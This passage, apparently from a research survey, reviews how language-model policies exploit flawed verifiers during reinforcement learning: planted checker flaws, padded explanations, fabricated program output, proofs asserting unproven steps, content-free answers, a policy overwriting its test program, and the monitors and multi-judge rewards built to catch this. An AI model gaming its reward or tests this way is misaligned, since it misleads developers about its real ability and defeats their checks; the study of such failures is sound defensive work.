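The experiments disagree about whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 programming problems, flipping verdicts on individual solutions and repeating each setting five times. At the same *J*, false positives did more harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false negatives did more harm on the school word problems of GSM8K.

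The difficulty of the problems may explain this, since the theory predicts that under GRPO false positives do more harm on hard problems and false negatives do more harm on easy ones. The programming problems were hard for the policy, which solved only about a fifth of them even with clean rewards, while GSM8K is easy for many language models.

However, difficulty doesn't explain the results of Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two policies on sums of decimal numbers, both starting at about 20% accuracy. Accepting half of the wrong answers did more harm to one policy, and rejecting half of the correct answers did more harm to the other. Gupta and Joshi give the figures for the programming experiment.

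| Experiment | Policy | *J* | Accuracy with mainly false positives | Accuracy with mainly false negatives | Accuracy with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, programming | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.3 | 14.6% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| Egashira and colleagues, sums | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5 | 82.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Egashira and colleagues, sums | OLMo3-7B | 0.5 | 87.4% | 80.0% | 93.5% |

In the two experiments on sums, all the errors were of one kind. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their design cannot show whether the two kinds of error have different effects. In each group, one random decision determined whether all passes became failures, and another whether all failures became passes. If either change happened alone, all rewards in the group were equal and the policy learned nothing from it. Swapping the two error rates would therefore make no difference.

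Whether random false positives or random false negatives do more harm seems to depend on the policy and the task. The evidence that false positives are worse is much stronger when the policy can learn to cause the errors.

### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Egashira and colleagues gave their checker fixed rules for making mistakes. The problems were arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the policy wrote four solutions to each. In some runs, the checker accepted any solution containing a chosen word, whether or not its answer was right. In others, it accepted answers close to the right one, or rejected correct answers in a particular format. The table gives the policies' true accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

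| Rule for errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Reject correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accept any solution containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accept any solution containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had different effects because each came with a different style of solution. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and then worked through the problem as usual. With "python", it wrote a program and made up the output. For the example above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Once nearly every solution contained the rewarded word, all rewards in a group were equal, so training had little further effect. Accuracy then stayed close to what the new style of solution achieved, which was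 moderate for "Certainly" and almost zero for "python".

The false negatives did much less harm because the policy could avoid them and still earn a reward for correct answers. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every solution written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. The Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo policy added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Both then learned to do the sums, but later than usual.

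The initial false positive rate predicted the policies' final accuracy poorly. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted answers to values on one side of the correct one, the checker made fewer errors at the start. But the policies ended up less accurate than those trained with the full range, probably because training pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

Zhu and Kang (2026) studied errors that stay fixed and that a policy cannot cause by changing its style. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model had given. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the average score over five mathematics test sets by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced, and by 9.8 points when all were. Cai and colleagues' forward correction did not help, even with the true error rates. A classifier that always misses the same false lemma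 in proofs of one theorem might have a similar effect.

### Predicting which features cause collapse

To explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python", Egashira and colleagues defined a feature's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the solutions that contain it, with each advantage calculated from the solution's true correctness. If one of four solutions is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and each wrong solution's is −0.58. A phrase that appears in the correct solution and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.58 in this group, and a phrase that appears only in wrong ones has −0.58.

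In one experiment, about 60 copies of OLMo3-7B were trained, each with a checker that accepted every solution containing a particular three-word phrase. Each copy had a different phrase, which appeared in 5% to 15% of solutions before training.

| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
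| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. Phrases with a negative advantage caused collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to disappear if they were rare. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem.

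Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as frequency multiplied by conditional advantage. This product reflects the idea that a feature needs to be common to have much effect, but it doesn't correctly rank even these four runs by damage. "To the result" has the largest absolute product, at 0.033, yet "reason step by", with a product of only −0.017, did far more damage. Treating frequency and conditional advantage as separate factors, as Egashira and colleagues do, fits the results better.

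A developer could not use either version to detect an unknown flaw in a classifier, because calculating the conditional advantage requires already knowing which feature the classifier wrongly rewards and having true verdicts on solutions that contain it.

### Preventing the collapse

A mistake is harder to exploit when the checker makes it only some of the time. When the checker accepted solutions containing "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy no longer used the trick and learned almost normally. This supports the earlier rule that all three checks must accept a proof. If the checks are independent, a trick that passes each one 80% of the time would pass all three only 51% of the time.

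Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with the oracle at regular intervals. Using the oracle in one step out of ten was mostly enough to prevent accuracy from levelling off early. For "python", this only slowed the collapse, and the oracle was needed in every second step to prevent it. The policy usually kept the rewarded feature but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the oracle.

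The experiment used 256 solutions per step for 500 steps, so an oracle used in every second step had to judge 64,000 solutions. Human experts could not check that many proofs.

### A reward with an exact measure of quality

The checkers in these experiments tested whether an answer was right, but not whether the reasoning was. Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task in which a program can also measure the quality of an explanation. Their policy model explained why a set of access-control rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, which gave 124,416 possible combinations. The program could try all of them to determine exactly which features were responsible for a decision.

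An explanation's true quality is high if it cites the responsible features and few others. One of the faulty rewards measured only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing extra features could not lower this reward, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one case, it cited eight features that were fully sufficient, but only three of them were responsible. The explanation's precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true quality, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.55 before small penalties for length and other faults.

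After 150 training steps, the faulty reward had reached 0.940 on new cases, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised true quality to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. A second lenient reward, which checked that the policy cited the responsible features but ignored any extra ones it cited, led to the same padding. That reward reached 0.974, with a true quality of 0.692.

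### Auditing the reward before training

Arunkumar and colleagues then tried to predict the damage without training a policy. They wrote test explanations of known quality, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones, and scored them with each faulty reward. They measured each reward's selection error, which is the probability that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with a tie counting as half. They also checked whether each reward overstated quality on average (optimistic) or understated it (pessimistic).

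| Training reward | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Some similar features treated as the same | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Responsible features cited, extra ones ignored | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Cited features sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Random errors in 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
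| Decision stated correctly | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The last row has the highest selection error but not the lowest quality. The policy stated nearly every decision correctly, so all rewards in a group were equal in 137 of the 150 steps, and training had little effect. To allow for this, the formula for the damage includes the fraction *u* of steps in which the rewards differed:

damage ≈ β × selection error × *u*

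Damage is the quality lost compared with training on the exact reward. In the first set of runs, β was 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and *u* = 0.6, the predicted damage is 0.22 for an optimistic reward and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. Estimating *u* requires a short trial run, so the prediction can't be made from the audit alone.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this formula to results they already had, then tested it with new software, a second base model and other changes. Training on the sufficiency reward reduced quality in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Optimistic rewards again reduced quality more than pessimistic ones with the same selection error. But the size of the loss from the sufficiency reward did not replicate, falling from 0.218 in the first set of runs to between 0.017 and 0.096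 in the new ones. Several planned tests did not explain the difference, though one showed that the policy's ability mattered, because a better-trained version of the same small model lost much more quality.

For true-or-false verdicts on proofs, the selection error equals one minus the balanced accuracy, so it would add nothing new. The audit was useful because its test explanations included padded ones, and the policy later learned to pad. A similar audit of a proof classifier would need false proofs like those the policy will write later in training, which a developer rarely has in advance.

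### From planted errors to real classifiers

In most of these experiments, the checker had one simple flaw. A real classifier is likely to have many, and even two can interact in unexpected ways. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule that accepts "Certainly" with the one that rejects English, giving the second rule priority. The Qwen policy switched to Chinese and stopped using "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed, while the OLMo policy collapsed completely.

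The flaws were also easy for a policy to find, because they depended on a word, an answer's distance from the truth or the number of features cited. A plausible false lemma may be harder for a policy to find, but it would also be harder for a developer to notice. None of the experiments used natural-language proofs, and most policies had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main runs with a 32-billion-parameter model and found the same pattern, so size alone may not protect a policy.

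A few runs used language models as judges instead of planting errors. In the access-control task, one judge caused no measurable harm, and true quality ended at 0.865. On the Python exercises, Plesner and colleagues had language models predict which tests a program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward kept rising while the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real test results. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one had lower precision. With only one run per judge, the experiment doesn't show which mistakes caused the decline, but the smaller judge did far more damage than randomly flipping 30% of groups.

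## Training runs in which the policy exploited the classifier

MiniMax gives the most detailed account of a policy learning to exploit a proof classifier that nobody had deliberately weakened. The company was training its M2 generation of models to write proofs, and a single language-model judge set the reward by scoring each solution against a marking scheme. At first the training metrics kept improving, as they would if the policy were getting better at mathematics.

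MiniMax then compared the training scores with those of an independent scorer, which it treated as an oracle. The policy was writing more solutions that received high scores from the judge but not from the oracle, and its style had changed greatly.

| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a training score of at least 0.7 and an oracle score of at most 0.3 | 2.9% | 8.0% |
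| Length of the written solution | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
| Solutions that open with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | 10% |
| Solutions that open with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

Numbered step headings and sections labelled "Verification" also spread, to between 70% and 80% of outputs.

### Four habits that earned reward

The most visible change was that the policy's written solutions and hidden reasoning both grew longer. A longer solution is more likely to mention the items in the marking scheme. MiniMax believes that length also made the judge more likely to accept an argument as sufficient.

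The policy also copied the format of reference solutions and marking schemes, with fixed headings, a section presented as a check of the result and a section for the final answer. These features make a proof easier to read, but the policy can produce them with almost no work, and they are weak evidence that the argument is valid.

The behavior that most directly affected correctness was asserting the hard step without proving it. The policy would write that the step "can be shown" or follows "after simplification". In a proof by induction, for example, it might work through the base case in full and then claim the inductive step in one sentence. A judge checking for an inductive step would find one. According to MiniMax, people notice such gaps easily, but a single judge sometimes gave these solutions high scores.

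The policy's writing also drifted towards phrasing that this judge scored highly. This overlaps with the other habits, since the judge may also give higher scores for length and headings. Adding a second judge with different biases could help, because it would not reward the same phrasing. MiniMax's later reward system uses several judges for this reason.

All of these habits can develop gradually. If solutions with a verification section score slightly higher than the others in their group, each update makes such sections slightly more common. MiniMax describes this as a slow shift in the policy's outputs, with no single moment at which exploitation began.

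### How much the M2 figures prove

The figure that rose from 2.9% to 8.0% is a share of all solutions, although MiniMax calls it a false positive rate. As a share of incorrect solutions, it would be higher. The figure also excludes milder disagreements, such as a training score of 0.8 and an oracle score of 0.4.

The oracle was imperfect too, and MiniMax does not say what it was or how often it was wrong. Oracle errors could produce the same rise. Suppose the oracle wrongly gave a low score to one in eight sound proofs, and the judge accepted no false ones. If the share of solutions that were sound and had high training scores grew from 23% to 64%, the measured disagreement would rise from 2.9% to 8.0% even though the policy was improving rapidly. The number of solutions that scored highly with both the judge and the oracle would show whether this happened, but MiniMax does not report it.

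The other evidence makes exploitation more likely than this alternative. Genuine progress in mathematics would not obviously make nine in ten solutions open with the same phrase, and steps asserted without proof are a real mathematical fault. MiniMax's conclusion that the policy was not really becoming more correct is plausible, but it comes from the company's description of its own run, which includes neither the underlying solutions nor a repeat of the run. The company had little reason to invent a failure, although the account helps justify the slower and more expensive system that replaced the single judge.

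### A verifier that did well on fixed answers

Studies of final-answer problems have better oracles, because correctness is easier to judge against a reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. A rule-based checker judged each answer first, and a small language model rechecked the answers it rejected, as in the TinyV rechecks described earlier. A wrong answer that the rules reject can therefore still earn a reward if the model accepts it.

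The first version used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model without further training. It raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests to 57.3%, from 55.0% with the rules alone. Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the verifier by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 checks whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. On answers the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. On fixed answers to DeepScaleR, the main set of training problems, the rules and the fine-tuned verifier together had a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 97.3%.

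The policy exploited the classifier despite these figures. At each checkpoint, the researchers had GPT-4o judge answers to 1,000 training problems. GPT-4o was fairly reliable at this task, since its judgments agreed closely with those of two people on a separate sample of 1,000 answers. Near step 450, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from the reward based on GPT-4o's judgments, which later fell steeply. The same happened on two other sets of problems.

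| Training problems | Step at which the rewards diverged | Accuracy with rules alone | Accuracy with the fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | about 450 | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 400 | 58.7% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | about 200 | 41.4% | 35.9% |

The mathematics rows show the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how far accuracy fell afterwards. In the science run, the policy ended up slightly below the 36.4% it scored before training. In these runs and in others that Gupta and Joshi survey, policies learned to submit outputs that had no mathematical content but that the judge accepted.

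Another research group's fine-tuned generative verifier avoided this outcome and raised accuracy on Skywork-OR1 to 60.6%, about two points above the rule-based verifier. It was considerably more accurate than Huang and colleagues' verifier on fixed answers, but it was also easy to fool with some kinds of worthless answer.

### Resistance from discriminative verifiers

Huang and colleagues built a test from 471 problems, pairing each with several kinds of worthless answer. Their fine-tuned verifier accepted between 10.6% and 35.0% of the answers in the six main categories. Two versions of xVerify, which they class as discriminative, accepted no more than 1.1% in any category. One of these versions has only half a billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the result.

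Their explanation is that the text being checked can steer a generative verifier's reasoning, which can't happen to a verifier that writes no reasoning. They also suggest that training on verdicts alone teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of an answer. The verifiers were also built differently in other ways that could account for the result, so the experiment doesn't establish either explanation.

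The 3-billion-parameter version also remained reliable as a reward. Over about 550 steps, the training reward and the oracle's reward never differed by more than 0.004, and accuracy on a 2024 competition test was highest at the end. This is encouraging, but it was a single run, and the verifier compared a short final answer with a reference answer, whereas a proof classifier usually has to judge pages of argument. The M2 policy exploited its judge with long, well-organised solutions, and this experiment does not show that a discriminative classifier would resist those.

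### Rewards built from step scores

A step-level reward model scores each step of a solution, which could make it harder for a bad argument to be judged correct. However, combining the scores into one reward creates new ways to exploit them. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared an answer checker with a reward equal to the product of step scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

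| Policy | Test | Trained with an answer checker | Trained with the product of step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | 71.11% | 31.16% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 39.80% | 14.20% |
| 7 billion parameters | GSM8K | 92.33% | 92.00% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 61.67% | 61.00% |

Each figure in a row comes from a separately trained model, so the drop from 71.11% to 31.16% is between models trained with different rewards, not within one run.

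The smaller policy's exploits resembled the M2 habits. Wrong solutions with high step scores were longer, had more steps and used certain stylistic words unusually often. One possible reason is that the reward is the product of the step scores. Ten safe steps that each score 0.99 give a reward of 0.90, while four such steps and one difficult step that scores 0.6 give only 0.58. Restating the problem therefore lowers the reward much less than attempting the hard part does.

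The 7-billion-parameter runs do not show that larger policies are safe, because they differed from the smaller model's runs in two other ways that could each have limited the damage. They allowed solutions of 2,048 tokens rather than 512, and they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. For example, a solution cut off before it reaches an answer can still receive a high product of step scores, and a 512-token limit makes such cutoffs more likely.

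The same step-score reward helped when the answer checker gave almost no training signal. Agrawal and colleagues trained only on 2,969 problems that the smaller policy had failed in every attempt. The policy then scored 64.52% on GSM8K with step scores and 49.43% with the answer checker. Their own method uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, and it reached 72.10% after training on the full set of problems. This safeguard does not transfer directly to proof training, which has no answer checker to score the other groups.

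### The reward that disappeared after rephrasing

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's reward came from its style. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with step-level reward models as the only source of reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while true accuracy stayed below 4%. A policy this small would probably have done badly on these problems under any reward, so the low accuracy is less remarkable than the nearly perfect reward.

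Rephrasing the policy's solutions removed 43% of the gain in reward, so that part depended on the wording. The remaining 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy had barely changed. Rephrasing does not correct a false argument or add substance to an empty one, and the reward models favoured both kinds. One encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and the other encouraged very short solutions that avoided errors by saying almost nothing.

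Little in earlier tests suggested this would happen. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions and made them wordier or terser, the reward changed by less than 0.1 for the vast majority, so both reward models appeared to ignore style. A deliberate attempt to inflate one model's scores had also failed, yet Gupta and Joshi note that a policy exploited that model in training.

### Why tests before training miss the flaw

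A classifier's accuracy is measured on solutions written before the policy began to adapt to the classifier. If a few unusual solutions score far too highly, they barely change that accuracy, but they receive the largest advantages in training.

A small test can easily miss such solutions. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the fixed test had 2,000 answers for each set of problems. In training, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per step, or about 3.7 million answers by step 450. If one answer in 10,000 had a form that fooled the verifier, the test would probably contain none, but the policy would have written about 370 by then, even if training did not make them more common.

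The same reasoning explains how style can have no effect on a reward model's scores for typical solutions and still earn a policy reward. The rephrasing test covered ordinary variations in wording, while training explored a much larger range and reinforced whatever earned a high reward.

Accuracy on fixed solutions can still rule out a poor classifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than when it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. But this accuracy would not have identified the fine-tuned verifier as more dangerous than the original. Gupta and Joshi also caution that nobody has directly measured how much tests on fixed outputs understate the exploitable errors that appear during reinforcement learning.

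### Flaws that the policy did not find

A classifier can have a serious flaw that the policy never exploits. Huang and colleagues' original verifier accepted more than 20% of the worthless answers in four of the six main categories, but its reward stayed close to the oracle's throughout training. They suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the flaw, but they did not test this by training a stronger one.

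The acceptance rates alone cannot explain why the policy exploited one verifier and not the other. For one of the two kinds of content-free output that the policy learned to use, the original verifier accepted 20.8% of outputs and the fine-tuned one accepted 10.6%. These rates are averages over many different outputs, so 10.6% could mean that the verifier accepts every output occasionally or that it accepts a few almost every time. This difference matters because the experiments with planted errors suggest that policies mainly exploit errors they can cause reliably.

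Other evidence supports the idea that a policy must be able to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. Only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. When six models were first fine-tuned on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, two began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all even after seeing the examples.

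A policy that is weak at mathematics can still exploit a classifier. The policies that exploited step scores had only 1.5 billion parameters, and padding a solution or saying very little requires no mathematical skill. Writing a convincing false lemma probably does require skill, so a stronger policy might find flaws in a proof classifier that a weaker one never reached. A training run without exploitation is therefore limited evidence about whether the next model will exploit the same classifier.

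### Warning signs during training

After the M2 run, MiniMax built a dashboard that monitors nine signals. Three of them concern scores:

- the gap between training and evaluation scores
- an abnormal split of the scores into two clusters
- the difference in scores between proofs and other solutions

Five concern the text itself:

- the length of the solution and of the hidden reasoning
- the spread of structural templates
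- the spread of similar openings
- the frequency of self-corrections such as "Wait" in the hidden reasoning
- phrases that assert a step without proving it

The ninth combines the evidence into an overall score. The direction of a change matters less than the change itself. The M2 solutions tripled in length, but one of Tiwari and colleagues' reward models encouraged very short solutions, which an alarm set only for growing length would have missed.

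These signals take little compute, but they mostly detect exploits that resemble the bad proofs their designers already know about. A policy that learned to use a plausible false lemma in otherwise ordinary proofs might not affect any of the five text signals. The theoretical result described earlier also applies here: training logs alone cannot reliably reveal errors that the classifier accepted.

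Scoring solutions with a second reward model can help detect exploitation of the first. Agrawal and colleagues did this on a set of solutions, fewer than 2% of which had correct final answers. Solutions from the policy trained on step scores averaged 0.51 from the reward model it was trained with and 0.03 from a different one. Solutions from their own method scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. A large gap suggests that the policy has adapted to how one model scores solutions, but there would be no gap if both models missed the same error.

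The most direct check is to have an oracle judge new solutions throughout training, as Huang and colleagues did. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the oracle's results beside the training reward, and measuring the classifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also ask researchers to report both the final and best checkpoints. In the DeepScaleR run, the best checkpoint was slightly better than the rules alone, but training later collapsed.

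Expert checks of this kind would be possible for proofs, though expensive. With 300 solutions sampled early in training and 300 late, a rise from 2.9% to 8.0% would be statistically significant about four times in five. The experts would need to read only the solutions with high training scores, since the others cannot count towards the figure. Using a language model instead of experts would cost less, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study outside mathematics in which policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the separate judge meant to measure their true quality.

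## Training runs in which the policy's proofs improved, and their safeguards

Several developers have trained policies on scores from learned classifiers, and the policies' proofs improved. The best-known example is DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model DeepSeek released in November 2025. In training, a classifier scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and this score determined most of the policy's reward. The rest depended on how well the policy judged its own proof.

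### DeepSeek's reward for honest self-assessment

The policy was at first a poor critic of its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the classifier easily found flaws. They therefore made it follow each proof with a list of the proof's problems and a predicted score. The reward is

*R* = *R*_format × (0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *R*_meta)

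where *s* is now the classifier's score, *s′* is the policy's prediction, and *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. *R*_format is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. The table gives the highest reward possible in each case, with *R*_format and *R*_meta both equal to 1.

| Classifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
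| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy can receive a reward of 0.24 for reporting that its proof failed, but receives nothing if it reports the failed proof as correct. Solving the problem still brings a much larger reward, so the best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before finishing. The trained model can do the same when it later revises its proofs.

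The term rewards honesty only when the classifier is right. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 1 to a proof that uses a false lemma. If the policy points out the error and predicts a score of 0, its reward drops from 1.00 to 0.76, so it learns to agree with the classifier even when the classifier is wrong.

### Alternating between classifier and prover

Shao and colleagues alternated between training the classifier and the prover, so that the classifier could learn from the errors in the prover's newest proofs. In each round, they trained the classifier first, then initialized the prover with the classifier's parameters and trained it on the classifier's scores. From the second round on, the new classifier started from a checkpoint that combined the skills of grading and writing proofs.

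In the last two rounds, the automated process described earlier supplied the labels for this retraining. If the classifier detects a subtle error in only one check out of ten, for example, 64 independent checks have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. Training on the resulting label then teaches the classifier to find such errors in a single check.

This is the clearest example of a developer retraining a classifier on proofs from the policy it rewards. But DeepSeek reports no comparison with a run that kept the first classifier throughout, so its results don't show how much the retraining contributed.

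### Contest results

In one test, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote eight proofs for each of 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league. It outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics tested. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because DeepSeek's own final classifier graded the proofs. That classifier's standards and earlier versions had shaped the training of DeepSeekMath-V2 but not of its competitors.

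The contest results are more convincing because mathematical experts graded the proofs, although they were not the contests' official graders.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 |

The highest human score on that Putnam was 90, but DeepSeekMath-V2 used far more than a single attempt per problem. It started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Its scores therefore reflect the combined effect of the prover, its ability to check proofs, and a large search. Shao and colleagues do not report contest scores for the starting model with the same search, so the effect of training cannot be isolated.

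### Nemotron: the same reward without self-assessment

In NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) simplified the recipe by setting the weight of the self-assessment term to zero, which left the proof score as the reward. They trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, on 9,597 problems. A DeepSeek model had judged that Nemotron solved each of these problems in one to three of four attempts.

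During training, GPT-5.5 graded the policy's proofs on 133 other problems. The scores it gave rose along with the reward, but the result appears only as a curve. GPT-5.5 was probably not the training judge, because NVIDIA ran that judge on its own machines, so the curve is reasonable evidence that the policy did more than learn one judge's preferences.

A second test used 30 olympiad-level problems, 20 of them unpublished, and a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each checkpoint wrote, checked and revised its own proofs.

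| Checkpoint | Jury score (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 162 |
| After fine-tuning on written proofs and checks | 165 |
| After reinforcement learning | 180 |

The 18-point gain is worth less than three complete problems, and some of it may come from better checking rather than better writing. The choice of problems also slightly favours the trained checkpoints. Moshkov and colleagues used a preliminary run of the original model to select problems of varied difficulty, including ten it had failed to solve. Bad luck in that run made a problem more likely to count as unsolved, but no problems were chosen because the trained checkpoints had failed them.

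NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 IMO combined all three checkpoints. Official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. This is the most independent grading of any system in this group, but it measures the combined system, not the effect of reinforcement learning. The four complete solutions show that model-based checking can select valid proofs on new problems.

Official grading also showed that a jury of models from other companies can make the same mistakes as the classifier it is meant to check. NVIDIA's classifiers and the jury both scored the system at about 32 points, but they gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders awarded one point each.

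### QED-Nano: gains in a small model

In QED-Nano, reinforcement learning measurably improved a model with only 4 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues first fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then trained it on the seven-point marking schemes described earlier, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. In this stage, the policy also learned to work in short stretches and summarise its progress between them.

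Gemini 3 Pro graded the results on two sets of proof problems, IMO-ProofBench and ProofBench. The third set, IMO-AnswerBench, has final answers.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| The same model with search | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
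| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |

Imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 produced nearly all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench. Reinforcement learning added only half a point there, but 11.6 points on ProofBench. The results with search used about 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt, so they reflect the extra computation more than the training.

The ten-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is reassuring because a policy cannot raise its score there by writing proofs that merely look good. But after fine-tuning, the model often repeated itself for hundreds of thousands of tokens, and early in reinforcement learning about 60% of its attempts hit the length limit. Training made its outputs shorter, so part of the gain may come from finishing more attempts, which could raise scores even if its mathematics improved little.

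Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes that the training judge, GPT-OSS-20B, applied, so the policy may have learned what Gemini tends to look for. To check, an experienced evaluator on the research team read a sample of the proofs. The evaluator mostly agreed with Gemini's grades, which were occasionally a little too generous, and found no clear sign that the policy was exploiting Gemini. The one large disagreement concerned a long calculation for Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, in which the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps. The review is weaker evidence about whether the policy learned to exploit GPT-OSS-20B, which set its reward.

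### MiniMax's four layers

After its M2 policy learned to exploit a single judge, MiniMax built a stricter reward system for M3, the next generation. The judges were mainly frontier models from outside the company, because its own models could not yet check proofs reliably. MiniMax describes four layers:

1. A program gives a reward of zero to solutions with obvious faults, such as excessive length or unorganised reasoning, without calling a judge.
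2. A language model rewrites the remaining solutions in a common format, so that fashionable headings or openings are less likely to influence the judges.
3. Three judges with different configurations score the solution from 0 to 1. They cover two models and two modes: one in which the judge applies a marking scheme, and one in which it has to find errors unaided.
4. The lowest score becomes the reward.

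Suppose a proof mentions every item in the marking scheme but relies on a false lemma. Two judges with the scheme give it 0.9 and 0.8, while a judge without the scheme notices the false lemma and gives it 0.2. The reward is the lowest score, 0.2. The average would have been 0.63 and the median 0.8, and either could have made this one of the best-rewarded proofs in its group.

The reward would also be 0.2 if the proof were sound but the third judge had misread it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes the same trade-off when one system checks a proof repeatedly, with the number of checks determining how strict the verification is.

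The second layer carries a different risk, because a model that rewrites a proof might also repair it. The judges in MiniMax's search system for M3 had a similar problem: they could fill in the missing steps of an unfinished argument and then give it full marks. MiniMax's prompts now require the judges to separate what the proof states from what they inferred, and MiniMax credits this change with some of the system's largest gains.

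### Dropping groups with nearly equal scores

MiniMax drops any group whose scores have a standard deviation below a threshold, to keep small, noisy differences in score from influencing the policy.

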